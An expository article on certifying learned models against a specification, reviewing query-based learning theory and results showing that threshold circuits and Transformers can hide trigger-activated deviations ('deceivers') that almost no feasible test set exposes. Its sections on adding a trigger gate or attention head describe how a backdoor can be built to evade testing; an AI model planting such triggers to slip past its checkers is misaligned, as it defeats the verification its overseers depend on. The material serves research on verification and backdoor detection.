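# Certifying learned models with queries: can membership queries, equivalence queries and traces rule out hidden deviations from a specification?

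## What it means to certify a learned model

Certifying a learned model means establishing that it gives the answer its specification requires on every possible input. Ordinary testing checks only a sample of inputs, so a model with a perfect score can still be wrong on inputs that nobody tried. Certification makes most sense for tasks with definite right answers, such as arithmetic, logical deduction or checking a record against a rule, because "correct on every input" has a clear meaning there. The theory comes mainly from computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computation learning requires, and from an older engineering literature on testing software and hardware against a design.

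Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, ask how many labelled examples it takes to establish that a trained model computes exactly the intended function. They prove that for threshold circuits (networks of simple weighted-vote gates) and transformers (the type of neural network behind large language models), this number can grow exponentially with the length of the input. They leave open whether richer access would avoid this growth, and suggest trying counterexamples from a trusted verifier and a view of the model's intermediate computations.

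### Target, candidate and certifier

The *target*, written f*, is the function that the specification demands. For example, it might take two whole numbers of m bits each and return 1 if the left number is greater than or equal to the right one, and 0 otherwise. The *candidate*, written h, is the trained model, which may or may not compute the target. A *certifier* is a procedure that queries the candidate and then accepts or rejects it. It gets the right answers from a *trusted oracle*, a source of information about the target that by assumption never errs. For number comparison, a line of ordinary code can serve as the oracle. A *hidden deviation* is a disagreement between candidate and target on inputs that testing has not reached, whether it comes from an accident of training or from deliberate tampering.

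Someone who has such an oracle may still have reason to use the candidate. Sometimes the oracle is slow or expensive, as a human expert can be, and sometimes the skill in question is part of a larger system. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, points out that people rarely use a language model as a calculator, but that multiplications occur within its longer arguments, where one error can invalidate the conclusion.

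The certifier also needs to assume a *hypothesis class*, written H, which is the set of functions the candidate might compute. For example, H could be everything that a network of a certain size can compute under some setting of its weights. Without such a restriction, only testing every input can rule out a deviation. There are 2^n inputs of n bits and 2^(2^n) yes/no functions on them. After k tests, 2^(2^n − k) of those functions still fit every answer, and only one of them is the target. The *version space* is the set of functions in H that fit all the answers so far. The certifier can safely accept once every function in the version space agrees with the target on the whole domain. A set of labelled inputs that shrinks the version space that far is a *certificate*. Two networks that give identical answers count as the same function, even if their weights differ.

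A language model is not quite a function in this sense, because its answer depends on the wording of the prompt and often on chance. Sato therefore fixes the model, the prompt and a deterministic way of generating the answer before testing. With five different prompts for the same multiplication task, the largest size up to which Qwen2.5-72B made no mistakes ranged from 40 to 45, so a certificate for one prompt is weak evidence about another.

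### Exact correctness and average error

Most of learning theory doesn't require an exactly correct hypothesis. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, inputs come from a probability distribution D, and the error of a hypothesis h is the probability that h(x) differs from f*(x) when x comes from D. A learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. The δ allows for an unlucky sample, and the ε allows for errors on very rare "corner cases". *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains that ruling out such errors may require exposure to every possible instance. Certification in the strict sense requires ruling them out.

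In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) contrast statistical learning, which minimises the average loss over a distribution of inputs, with exact learning, which minimises the largest loss on any single input. The largest loss is the same as the worst average loss over all possible distributions. For a yes/no target, it is 0 if the candidate is right on every input and 1 if it is wrong on any.

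Sato's measurements show how much the two standards can differ for a real model. The "zero-error horizon" is the largest size n such that a model solves every instance up to size n, and Sato finds it by running all the instances instead of sampling them. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-32B both get 98.6% of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons are 42 and 33. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, answered all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 correctly when it worked without tools or written reasoning, then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. It also misjudged whether the string 11000 contains an odd or even number of ones. Within the horizon, and for the one prompt tested, such an exhaustive check is an exact certificate that needs no assumption about H, but it is feasible only because the domain is tiny.

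*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) studies adversaries who alter inputs after training. It uses one intermediate standard, "exact-in-the-ball" robustness, which requires the hypothesis to agree with the ground truth at every point within some distance of a natural input. If that distance grows until the ball covers the whole space, the hypothesis must match the ground truth everywhere.

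### Kinds of access

How hard certification is depends on what the certifier may see. In rough order of strength, the kinds of access are these:

1. Passive labelled samples. Inputs arrive at random together with the target's answers, and the certifier compares the candidate's answers with them. An ordinary test set is of this kind.
2. Chosen inputs. The certifier picks an input and obtains the answer. Learning theorists call this a *membership query*.
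3. Counterexamples. The certifier submits an *equivalence query*, which asks whether two functions agree everywhere. The reply is either "yes" or an input on which they differ.
4. Traces. The certifier reads the intermediate steps by which the model reached its answer, such as the carries in a long addition, and can object to a bad step even where the final answer happens to be right.
5. Weights. The certifier holds the model's trained parameters and can analyse them or search them for trouble.

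The order is only rough. Someone who holds the weights knows in principle exactly which function the candidate computes, but may have to search for a very long time to find an input where it departs from the target. A counterexample oracle supplies that input at once but reveals nothing about the model's internals. *Black Box Checking*, by Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, describes a similar divide in engineering between model checking, which examines a known design, and testing, which examines an implementation whose structure is often unknown.

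Some types of query also help more than others. Gourdeau compares random examples with membership and equivalence queries restricted to the neighbourhood of the training points. For some very simple classes of rules, under uniformly random inputs, a learner with membership queries still needs an amount of data exponential in the number of bits the adversary may change, whereas equivalence queries make robust learning possible if they cover every input the adversary can produce.

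### How the roles differ from exact learning

The theory of these queries was developed for a different problem, identifying an unknown set. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a learner with a list of hypotheses, one of which is right. The learner can query oracles and must eventually halt with the exactly correct hypothesis. In the paper's poker example, the unknown set contains the pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query asks whether one specific hand beats another. An equivalence query proposes a rule, such as "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". A possible counterexample is a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which satisfies the rule but loses. The learner always knows its own hypothesis, because it wrote it down, but does not know the target.

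Unlike a learner, a certifier starts with the specification, or at least an oracle for it, and does not know what the candidate computes. It therefore sends membership queries to the candidate and compares the answers with those of the trusted oracle. An equivalence query is one of many steps for a learner, but for a certifier, deciding whether the candidate equals the target is the entire problem. An oracle that could reliably answer that query would solve the problem with a single reply, so any result that assumes equivalence queries raises the question of who answers them in practice.

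*On the Correspondence Between Conformance Testing and Regular Inference* (Berg, Grinchtein and colleagues, 2005) compares testing a black box against a given finite-state machine with inferring an unknown machine from its behaviour. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and reacts to each input symbol. Both tasks need an assumption, since infinitely many machines fit any finite set of observations. A common one in testing is that the black box has no more states than the specification. Under a shared assumption, the two tasks need the same evidence. Observations that prove a black box equivalent to machine M would also let a learner deduce M from scratch, and observations that single out one machine also serve as a test suite for it. Knowing the specification lets the certifier work out beforehand which tests would be decisive, while a learner has to discover them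 as it goes.

The certifier's task also has approximate versions. *Approximate Testing and Learnability* (Romanik, 1992) defines testing as producing a finite set of examples that distinguishes one concept from all others in the class that differ from it by more than a stated error bound. By design, such a test need not detect deviations within that bound.

### Why a clean test record does not certify

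György and colleagues give two examples in which random testing fails even though the models are simple. Both use linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the sum with a threshold.

Two functions on d-bit inputs can differ on a single input, as when one always returns 0 and the other returns 1 only on the all-zero input. György and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 shows that if samples are drawn uniformly at random from all 2^d inputs, and their number grows more slowly than 2^d, any learner fails with constant probability to identify at least one of these two functions when it is the true one. With d = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10^30 inputs. Low average error is much easier to achieve in the same setting, where on the order of d² samples, up to logarithmic factors, bring the error of a linear classifier below 1/d. The failure to identify the function occurs even though every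 input has the same positive chance of appearing, so it does not require a distribution that leaves out part of the input space, which is often blamed for failures of generalisation.

One weakness of this pair is that one of the labels almost never appears. György and colleagues avoid this with an example that compares two m-bit numbers. One function tests whether the left number is greater than or equal to the right, and the other tests whether it is strictly greater. Each returns 0 on about half of all inputs, so both labels are common. The functions disagree exactly when the two numbers are equal, which happens for 2^m of the 2^(2m) possible inputs, a fraction of 2^−m.

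When m = 32, the input has 64 bits, so there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs. Roughly 4.3 billion of these are ties, or one pair in 4.3 billion. If the specification requires "greater than or equal" and the model has learned "greater than", a test on a million random pairs has a 99.98% chance of missing the fault, and a test on a billion pairs has a 79% chance. The table gives the number of random pairs needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one tie.

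| Bits per number (m) | Possible inputs | Share of ties | Random pairs for a 95% chance of one tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65,536 | 1 in 256 | about 770 |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | 1 in 65,536 | about 196,000 |
| 32 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1 in 4.3 billion | about 12.9 billion |

The general statement is their Theorem 3.2. For a fixed distribution over inputs and a hypothesis class H, p is the smallest probability, over all pairs of different functions in H, that the two give different outputs on a random input. With fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, for every learner there is at least one function in H that it fails to identify with probability at least 1/4. For the 32-bit comparison, 1/(2p) is 2^31, or about 2.1 billion.

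The proof uses two functions, g and g′, that disagree on a random input with probability p. They agree on all n examples with probability (1 − p)^n. When they do, the labelled data are the same whichever function produced the labels, so the learner returns the same answer for both and is wrong for at least one. The learner's failure probabilities for g and g′ therefore add up to at least (1 − p)^n, which is at least 1 − np. If n is below 1/(2p), the sum exceeds 1/2, so one of the two probabilities exceeds 1/4.

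The same argument applies almost unchanged to a certifier. Suppose the target is "greater than or equal" and the candidate is either that or "greater than". If the sample contains no ties, the certifier gets the same record for the correct candidate as for the incorrect one, so it has to give both the same verdict, however it analyzes the sample.

The theorem applies only to random inputs. A certifier that can choose its inputs, and knows that only these two functions are possible, needs one query on any pair of equal numbers. The bound also depends on the closest pair of functions in H, so it can be small for one class and very large for a slightly larger class that contains a near-copy of the target. György and colleagues note that the theorem guarantees failure on some function in the class, not necessarily the one a developer cares about, and they extend it to particular targets for learners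 with certain symmetries. There is a matching upper bound up to a factor of log |H|, so the size of the smallest disagreement region largely determines how many random samples are needed.

### Whether exactness is worth the trouble

György and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue from results like these that, for AI systems that must reason deductively, researchers should aim for correctness on all inputs instead of optimising average performance over some distribution. One reason they give is that every step of a deduction has to be right. Another is that the developer of a general-purpose system does not know which inputs its users will send, and so has no distribution to average over.

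The comparison example makes this second argument look good, I think it is fair to say, better than the general statement does.

Ties are extremely rare among uniformly random pairs but common in practice, as when an applicant scores exactly the pass mark or a payment exactly matches the balance. A model that has learned "greater than" gets every such case wrong, whatever its error rate on random pairs. György and colleagues also argue that as societies grant models more agency, even an unlikely mistake becomes unacceptable if its outcome could be catastrophic.

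They also present the opposing view, that existing methods are working. Developers train larger models, find where they fail, add data and train again. This has produced advances that were hard to imagine a decade earlier, and it might eventually produce exactness, or systems coherent enough for all practical purposes. Theorem 3.2 does not rule that out. Sato's figures lend it some support, since the error-free range of the Qwen2.5 models grows from 0 for the smallest to 42 for the largest, though not steadily. Good average performance may be enough for uses where a rare error does little harm. The safety argument applies only where a single failure would be very harmful.

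György and colleagues concede that exactness is hard to verify. Even for a network that compares two m-bit numbers, one might have to run all 2^(2m) inputs to be sure it is always correct. At m = 32 and a billion evaluations per second, that would take about 585 years. Verification is harder still for natural language, because the same statement can be phrased in so many ways. They suggest formal verification, interpretability research and adversarial search as ways forward, and they maintain that exactness is a worthwhile goal even where nobody can confirm that a model has reached it. A developer who accepts this can still reach deployment with a model that may well be exact and no practical way to find out.

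## How many labelled examples a certificate needs

Random testing takes billions of examples to tell "greater than" from "greater than or equal" on 32-bit numbers, while a single pair of equal numbers is enough. A fairer measure of how hard a target is to certify is therefore its *certificate size*, cert(f*, H), which is the number of examples in the smallest certificate for f* within H. The full domain is always a certificate, so the certificate size is at most 2^n for n-bit inputs.

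Learning theorists have studied the same quantity as a measure of teaching. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) imagine a teacher who shows labelled examples to a learner, who may then choose any hypothesis that fits them. The teacher therefore has to pick examples that only the right hypothesis fits. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the number of examples needed for its hardest member. In *On Exact Specification by Examples*, Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues (1992) call the number needed for an individual function its *specification number*, which for f* is cert(f*, H). A certifier is in the teacher's position because it has to plan for the worst function that fits its examples.

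Certificates can be very small. Take five-bit inputs and the rule "bit 1 is 0, bit 2 is 1 and bit 5 is 1", and let H contain all rules that fix some of the bits in this way. Goldman and Kearns's method gives five labelled examples that no other rule in H fits. The inputs 01001 and 01111 are positive and differ on bits 3 and 4, so the rule can't depend on those bits. The inputs 11001, 00001 and 01000 are negative and differ from 01001 only in bits 1, 2 and 5 respectively, so the rule must fix those three bits.

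Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest certificate amounts to the minimum set cover problem, in which every wrong function in H must be covered by at least one input on which it errs. That problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves it in general. The lower bounds below hold even for a certifier that can find the smallest test set without any computation.

### Every class has an easy member

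The certificate size depends on the class as well as the target. If the target always returns 0 and the only alternative in H always returns 1, one example is enough. If H instead contains, for every input, a function that returns 1 on that input alone, each example eliminates only one alternative, so the certifier has to test all 2^n inputs. Every other function in this second class can be certified with one positive example.

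Every finite class H has some member with a certificate of at most log2|H| examples, rounded up. The proof is a procedure that builds the function and its certificate together. It starts with all of H. While two or more functions remain, it picks an input on which they disagree, splits them by their answers, and keeps the smaller group. Each step adds one example and discards at least half of the remaining functions, so after at most log2|H| steps, rounded up, one function is left. It is the only one in H that fits all the examples.

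This bound is far smaller than the number of possible inputs, even for large models. A network with 200,000 parameters of 16 bits each can compute at most 2^3,200,000 different functions, so at least one of them has a certificate of no more than 3.2 million examples, while there are 1.8 × 10^19 possible 64-bit inputs. But the procedure also determines the labels, so it ends at whichever function lies on the smaller side of every split, and that function is unlikely to be one that anybody wants to compute.

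Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, treat the halving bound as folklore and discuss a sharper one, under which the easiest member of any class needs at most on the order of d² examples. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class produce every possible pattern of answers. It is an open problem whether on the order of d examples are enough. The paper also shows that always choosing the single example that eliminates the most functions can do no better than halving, even for a class of rectangles with VC dimension at most 4.

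For some classes the logarithmic bound holds for every member. Goldman and Kearns prove this for classes closed under exclusive-or, meaning that the exclusive-or of any two functions in the class is also in the class. One example is the class of parity functions, which report whether a chosen subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. There are 2^n parity functions on n bits, and n examples certify any one of them. The bound holds because any input that eliminates one surviving rival eliminates at least half of them. If g1 is a surviving rival that errs on the input and g2 is one that does not, the exclusive-or of f*, g1 and g2 is also a surviving rival that errs there, and each choice of g2 gives a different one. Threshold circuits with a fixed number of gates are not closed under exclusive-or, so this argument does not apply to them.

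### Wrong functions with disjoint errors

The lower bound of Back de Luca and Fountoulakis follows from a counting argument. Suppose H contains N wrong functions, no two of which err on the same input. A labelled example eliminates only the functions that err on it, so it eliminates at most one of the N. A test set with fewer than N examples therefore fails to eliminate at least one wrong function and is not a certificate, so cert(f*, H) is at least N. This is the *disjoint-disagreement principle*, and the N wrong functions are called *deceivers*.

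We can get exponentially many deceivers by choosing t of the n input bits. For each of the 2^t patterns on these bits, the inputs with that pattern form a *trigger block*, and the blocks do not overlap. If H contains a deceiver for each block, which errs somewhere inside the block and is right everywhere outside it, every certificate needs at least 2^t examples. A full list of the deceivers and their errors would not reduce this number, since the certifier would still need an example from every block. The remaining question is whether a realistic class contains all these deceivers.

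### One extra gate

Each gate in a threshold circuit is a linear classifier, which returns 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis turn any circuit that computes the target into a deceiver by adding one gate.

The new gate detects the trigger pattern. It adds the bits that should be 1, subtracts those that should be 0, and fires if the result is at least the number of bits that should be 1. For the pattern 1, 0, 1 on the first three bits, it computes x1 − x2 + x3 and fires if the sum is at least 2, which happens only when x1 and x3 are 1 and x2 is 0.

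Next, they connect this gate to the circuit's output gate with weight M or −M. If the output gate has weights w_j and threshold θ, then M = Σ|w_j| + |θ| + 1 is large enough to outweigh its other inputs and its threshold. Inside the trigger block, the circuit then returns 1 if the weight is M and 0 if it is −M. For each block, they choose the sign that makes this answer wrong on at least half of the block's inputs. Outside the block, the new gate returns 0, so the circuit computes what it did before. The new gate is parallel to the existing gates, so the depth does not grow as long as the class allows a depth of two.

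This proves the theorem for threshold circuits. For every depth d of at least 2, every gate budget s, every target that a circuit within these limits can compute, and every t from 1 to n, the target's certificate among circuits with s + 1 gates and the same depth has at least 2^t examples. When t = n, each block is a single input, so the certificate must include the whole domain.

For comparison, certificates among single gates are usually small. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) explains their size geometrically. A gate on n bits has n weights and one threshold, so it is a point in a space of n + 1 dimensions. Each input defines a hyperplane containing the gates whose weighted sum on that input equals the threshold. These hyperplanes cut the space into regions, one for each function, and the smallest certificate for a function consists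 of the inputs whose hyperplanes form the walls of its region. This certificate contains at least n + 1 inputs for every function, and at most 2n on average across functions.

Some functions need far more labelled examples, such as the majority function on 21 bits, which returns 1 if at least 11 bits are 1. For any input with exactly 10 or 11 ones, a slight change of weights flips the answer on that input only, so the certificate must contain all 705,432 of these inputs. The table compares this function with two easier targets, in circuits of depth at most two.

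| Target on 21-bit inputs | Certificate among single gates | With up to two gates | With up to three gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 bits are 1 | 22 | 2,097,152 | 2,097,152 |
| At least 11 bits are 1 | 705,432 | 2,097,152 | 2,097,152 |
| Either exactly one bit or all 21 bits are 1 | not computable | 254 | 2,097,152 |

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis work out the third target in full. For n ≥ 4, its certificate among two-gate circuits has exactly n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2 examples, which are all the inputs with 0, 1, 2, n − 1 or n ones. At n = 21, allowing a third gate raises the certificate from 254 examples to the entire domain of 2^21 = 2,097,152 inputs. The certificate can also be large when the architecture has no spare gate, as the majority function shows.

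Some kinds of circuit are less sensitive. In constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates, the construction adds up to two gates and one level of depth. If every gate takes at most two inputs, the detector needs more gates as the pattern gets longer. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's bound for k spare gates is then about 2^(k/4), up to a maximum of 2^n. As far as this argument goes, a tight limit on the number of gates can still reduce the number of examples needed for these circuits.

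### The same construction in a Transformer

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis build their deceivers directly inside a Transformer, because existing results show that threshold circuits can simulate certain Transformers but not that Transformers can simulate every threshold circuit. In their model, each attention head averages the values at the positions with the highest score, and all numbers have finite precision. The enlarged architecture has the same number of layers and the same precision as the original, but adds one attention head in the final layer and six coordinates to the residual stream, the vector each position carries from layer to layer.

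Four of the new coordinates label each position as a match, a mismatch or irrelevant to the pattern. The new head scores mismatches 2, matches 1 and irrelevant positions 0. If any selected bit is wrong, the head averages over mismatches only and returns 0; if all are right, it averages over matches and returns 1. The other two coordinates carry copies of this result to the final readout, where each copy shifts the model's score by the largest number its arithmetic can represent. The construction uses two copies because a single shift might only bring the score to zero, which counts as "yes".

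As before, every target that the original architecture computes needs at least 2^t examples in the enlarged one, for any t from 1 to n. If the number of parameters grows only polynomially with the input length and the precision only logarithmically, then by halving, the original architecture also computes some function with a polynomial-size certificate. After the enlargement, that function too needs exponentially many examples to certify. The setting is idealised, since practical Transformers use soft attention, which gives every position some weight.

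### Which targets are hard

The halving argument shows that some function in the enlarged class has a small certificate, and the theorem shows that every function in the original class needs exponentially many examples. These results are compatible because the function with the small certificate must lie in the enlarged class but outside the original one. Computing that function takes the extra gate, so none is left for building a deceiver.

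For example, suppose the target is a logical rule that returns 1 if all three bits in any of ten separate groups are 1. This rule has ten terms, one per group. Let H contain all rules with at most ten terms, where each term requires certain bits to be 1. Then 40 examples are enough to rule out every other rule in H. For each group, the certifier tests the input in which only those three bits are 1, followed by the three inputs obtained by setting one of them to 0. Any rule in H that fits these examples must use one term for each group, which leaves no terms for a deviation.

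If an eleventh term is allowed, the certificate for this target needs at least 3^10 = 59,049 examples, as Lee, Servedio and Wan show in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*. There are 3^10 inputs with exactly one 0 in each group, and the target returns 0 on all of them. For any one of these inputs, an extra term that requires all twenty of its 1-bits changes the output only on that input, because turning on any further bit would complete a group. The certificate must therefore include every one of these inputs. Goldman and Kearns had noted the underlying problem that examples can force a learner to add terms but cannot limit how many it uses.

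Lee and colleagues also prove that, averaged over all rules with at most s terms, about ns examples are enough. The average is this low because almost all of these rules need all s terms, which makes them easy to identify from few examples. This result helps little with certification, because a specification is not a random draw from the class. Developers normally train networks with far more capacity than the task requires, so the target is one of the exceptional functions that need less capacity than the class allows.

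Servedio's earlier paper, *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (2001), proves a similar but weaker result, that the teaching dimension of polynomial-size monotone formulae is exponential. This answered a question from Goldman and Kearns about monotone circuits. Since the teaching dimension refers to the hardest member of a class, the result shows that hard targets exist but not that any particular target is hard, so a developer could reasonably hope to be working on an easier one. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's theorem rules this out for any target that a threshold circuit can compute with at least one gate fewer than the size limit.

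### A recognizer for binary addition

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis apply the construction to a task with an obvious specification. The input is two n-bit numbers, a and b, and a proposed (n + 1)-bit sum z. The target accepts if z = a + b and rejects otherwise.

The smallest threshold circuit that checks whether z = a + b has two gates. Let Δ = z − a − b and M = 2^(n+1), which is always larger than Δ. The first gate returns q = 1 if Δ is at least 1, and the output gate accepts if Δ − Mq is at least 0. When the sum is right, Δ and q are both 0, so the circuit accepts. When z is too small, Δ is negative and q is 0, so the circuit rejects. When z is too large, q is 1 and Δ − M is negative, so the circuit rejects.

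A deceiver is the same circuit with a third gate added, which fires when a equals some fixed number and connects to the output gate with weight M. The deceiver therefore accepts every proposed sum when a is that number. For example, a deceiver whose number is 37 accepts 37 + 5 = 400 but handles all other values of a correctly. There are 2^n deceivers, one for each value of a, and no two of them err on the same input.

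With 8-bit numbers there are 33,554,432 possible inputs and 256 deceivers, each of which errs on 130,816 inputs (0.39%). A test set designed for this family needs exactly 256 examples to rule out every deceiver, one wrong sum for each value of a. If the certifier instead draws 256 inputs at random, about 94 deceivers remain on average, and it needs about 1,420 random inputs to bring the expected number below one. With 32-bit numbers, the smallest test set that rules out the family has 4.3 billion examples, and random sampling needs about 95 billion to meet the same expected-number threshold.

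These numbers are for deceivers that depend only on a. If the third gate may read all 3n + 1 input bits, it can change the answer on any single input, so by the general theorem the certificate for addition among three-gate circuits is the whole domain. The smaller family is the stronger practical example, though, because a circuit that accepts any sum, correct or not, for one value of a is badly broken.

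### Certificates that allow some mistakes

Perhaps a certificate should only have to rule out functions that are far from the target, as in Romanik's approximate testing, rather than every function that differs from it. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis find that the number of labelled examples this requires depends on whether the tolerance is a number of mistakes or a share of all inputs.

Suppose first that the certifier accepts any function with at most R mistakes in total. A deceiver for a block of 2^(n−t) inputs errs on at least half of them. If R is below 2^(n−t−1), every deceiver makes more than R mistakes, and the certificate needs 2^t examples as before. For 64-bit inputs and a tolerance of a million mistakes, t can be as large as 43, which gives about 8.8 trillion examples. If R grows only polynomially with n, the number of examples still grows exponentially.

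A certificate needs far fewer examples under a relative tolerance, where the certifier accepts any function that errs on at most a fraction ε of the inputs. Each unacceptable function errs on more than that fraction, so an average input exposes more than a fraction ε of the remaining unacceptable functions, and the best input exposes at least as many. Testing the best input each time leaves fewer than |H|(1 − ε)^m unacceptable functions after m examples. This bound falls below one once m reaches ln|H|/ε, where ln is the natural logarithm. For circuits and Transformers of polynomial size, ln|H| is polynomial in n, and so is the number of examples for any fixed ε.

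A fraction ε of all inputs is still ε × 2^n inputs. The next table assumes 64-bit inputs and a class that contains all the block deceivers and has at most 2^3,200,000 functions, the bound for the network with 200,000 parameters. The lower bounds use the largest t for which the deceivers still exceed the tolerance.

| Tolerated error rate ε | Mistakes this permits | Examples needed, at least | Examples that suffice |
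|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 32 | 2.2 × 10^8 |
| 1 in a million | 1.8 × 10^13 | 262,144 | 2.2 × 10^12 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.8 × 10^7 | 2.7 × 10^11 | 2.2 × 10^18 |
| 0 | none | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.8 × 10^19 |

Both bounds grow in proportion to 1/ε, so reducing ε tenfold requires roughly ten times as many examples. How useful a given tolerance is depends on which inputs the model gets wrong. In comparisons of two 32-bit numbers, ties are far rarer than one in a million, so a model that gets every tie wrong could still receive a certificate with that tolerance.

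### How far the argument reaches

All of these lower bounds describe the worst case over a class. They show that the architecture can represent a deceiver, but they do not establish how likely training is to produce one. Nobody has shown that gradient descent, the usual training method, would produce a detector for one pattern and give it a weight that overrides the rest of the network. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis ask whether the biases of training restrict which functions arise, making certification easier than the bounds suggest. Their trained Transformers are relevant to this question, although those models err for reasons other than an inserted trigger.

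If training is this selective, H should be smaller. A class with N members never needs more than N − 1 examples, because one example is enough to rule out each wrong function. But the certificate is then only as strong as the argument for excluding the other functions. Labelled examples can't justify excluding them, since the excluded deceivers may fit every example. The justification has to come from an understanding of the training process or from the weights.

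The worst case is harder to dismiss when somebody may have tampered with the model. The proof shows how to build a deviation by picking a pattern and adding one gate to a correct circuit. If the pattern is long enough, any feasible set of tests chosen without knowledge of it would catch the deviation only by extraordinary luck. The tendencies of gradient descent offer no protection against a deviation that someone adds deliberately.

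## What choosing the inputs adds

A certifier that can choose its inputs can also use each answer to choose the next query. Choosing inputs can greatly reduce the number of queries needed, but waiting for each answer before choosing the next input doesn't reduce it further if the candidate is correct.

### When one well-chosen input is enough

In the comparison of 32-bit numbers, one query on a pair of equal numbers replaces billions of random queries. This requires knowing that the candidate computes either "greater than or equal" or "greater than". If H also contains, for every pair of numbers, a function that differs from "greater than or equal" only on that pair, the certifier has to try all 2^64 pairs.

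Angluin uses an imaginary adversary to show that choosing queries based on earlier answers does not help in a class like this. A learner has to find the one n-bit string that an unknown set contains. The adversary answers "no" to each membership query and crosses the queried string off its list of possibilities, without choosing the right string in advance. While two strings remain, either could be the right one, so the learner needs 2^n − 1 queries in the worst case. A certifier needs one more, because a candidate that has been right on 2^n − 1 inputs may still be wrong on the last one.

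### Why the answers give no guidance

A similar argument works for every hypothesis class H. Suppose a deterministic certifier accepts the target and rejects every other function in H. When the candidate equals the target, the certifier queries some inputs x1, ..., xq, receives the target's answers and accepts.

If these inputs were not a certificate, H would contain a wrong function g that agrees with the target on all of them. When the certifier runs on g, its first query is again x1, because it has no answers yet. g gives the same answer as the target, so the next query is again x2, and so on to the end. The certifier therefore obtains the same record and accepts g, which it should reject. So the queries must form a certificate, and there are at least cert(f*, H) of them.

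Bshouty (2017) uses this argument in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* to show that the inputs an adaptive learner queries when the unknown function is h must form a teaching set for h. Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues prove the same for other types of query in *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities*. The version for certifiers is derived from their results. The bound is exact because a certifier can always query the smallest certificate and accept if every answer is correct.

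An adaptive certifier in effect works through a fixed list of inputs and can stop early, which saves queries only on bad candidates. The certifier can get the right answers from the trusted oracle, so a candidate that keeps giving those answers adds no information that could guide the next choice. A wrong answer would be informative, but the certifier can then reject the candidate and stop.

The exponential bounds for labelled examples therefore apply to chosen queries too. For threshold circuits with one spare gate, the certifier needs 2^n queries in the worst case, however it chooses them.

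### Certifiers that use chance

Anyone who knows a fixed list of test inputs can tamper with the model by putting the deviation on an input outside the list. Choosing the inputs at random removes this weakness, but the chance of finding the deviation can still be tiny. The following bound is again a derivation.

Suppose H contains 2^t deceivers, no two of which err on the same input, and the candidate is one of them, drawn uniformly at random. The certifier may flip coins and make up to q queries. Once the results of the coin flips are fixed, the certifier is deterministic, and as long as it receives only right answers, it follows a single list of at most q inputs. Each input exposes at most one deceiver, so the list exposes at most q of the 2^t. The chance of exposing the candidate is therefore at most q/2^t for any results of the coin flips, and so also on average over them.

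The certifier could also reject a candidate without finding an error, but then it would sometimes reject a correct one. If it rejects a correct candidate with probability at most α, it rejects the random deceiver with probability at most α + q/2^t.

With t = 64 and a billion queries, q/2^t is about 5.4 × 10^−11, or one in 18 billion. An even chance of exposing the deceiver requires at least 2^63 queries, which would take 292 years at a billion per second. A 64-bit trigger is as short as eight characters of plain text.

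Random testing does almost as well here as the best possible choice of inputs. In the construction of Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, each deceiver errs on at least half of its trigger block, so a random input exposes it with probability at least 1/2^(t+1). If the certifier can make far fewer than 2^t queries, choosing them well at most roughly doubles its chance of exposing the deceiver. Choosing inputs helped so much in the number comparison because the certifier knew exactly where the two functions disagreed.

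### Identifying a function and confirming it

Choosing each query after seeing the earlier answers helps a learner much more than it helps someone checking a program against a specification. Suppose a program passes every applicant whose score reaches some cut-off, and there are 2^20 possible cut-offs. A learner that halves the range with each query finds the right one in 20 queries. A list fixed in advance would need 1,048,575 scores, because neighbouring cut-offs differ on only one score. But if the specification gives the cut-off, a checker can confirm it with two queries, one at the cut-off and one at the score just below.

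The table compares these tasks for four classes. The counts are worst cases and follow directly from the definitions.

| Possible functions | Identify with a fixed list | Identify adaptively | Confirm a given function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all scores from a cut-off upwards (2^20 cut-offs) | 1,048,575 | 20 | 2 |
| Report whether a chosen subset of 20 bits has an odd number of ones | 20 | 20 | 20 |
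| Accept exactly one of 2^20 inputs | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | 1 |
| Accept one of 2^20 inputs or none | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 for "none", otherwise 1 |

When every function in the class accepts exactly one input, a single example confirms any of them, so the teaching dimension of Goldman and Kearns is 1. A learner still needs over a million queries to identify the function, a difficulty the teaching dimension doesn't reflect. *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* (Hegedüs, 1995) extended the idea to functions outside the class. For any function h, a specifying set is a set of inputs on which at most one member of the class agrees with h. The *generalized teaching dimension* is the size of the smallest specifying set for the worst possible h.

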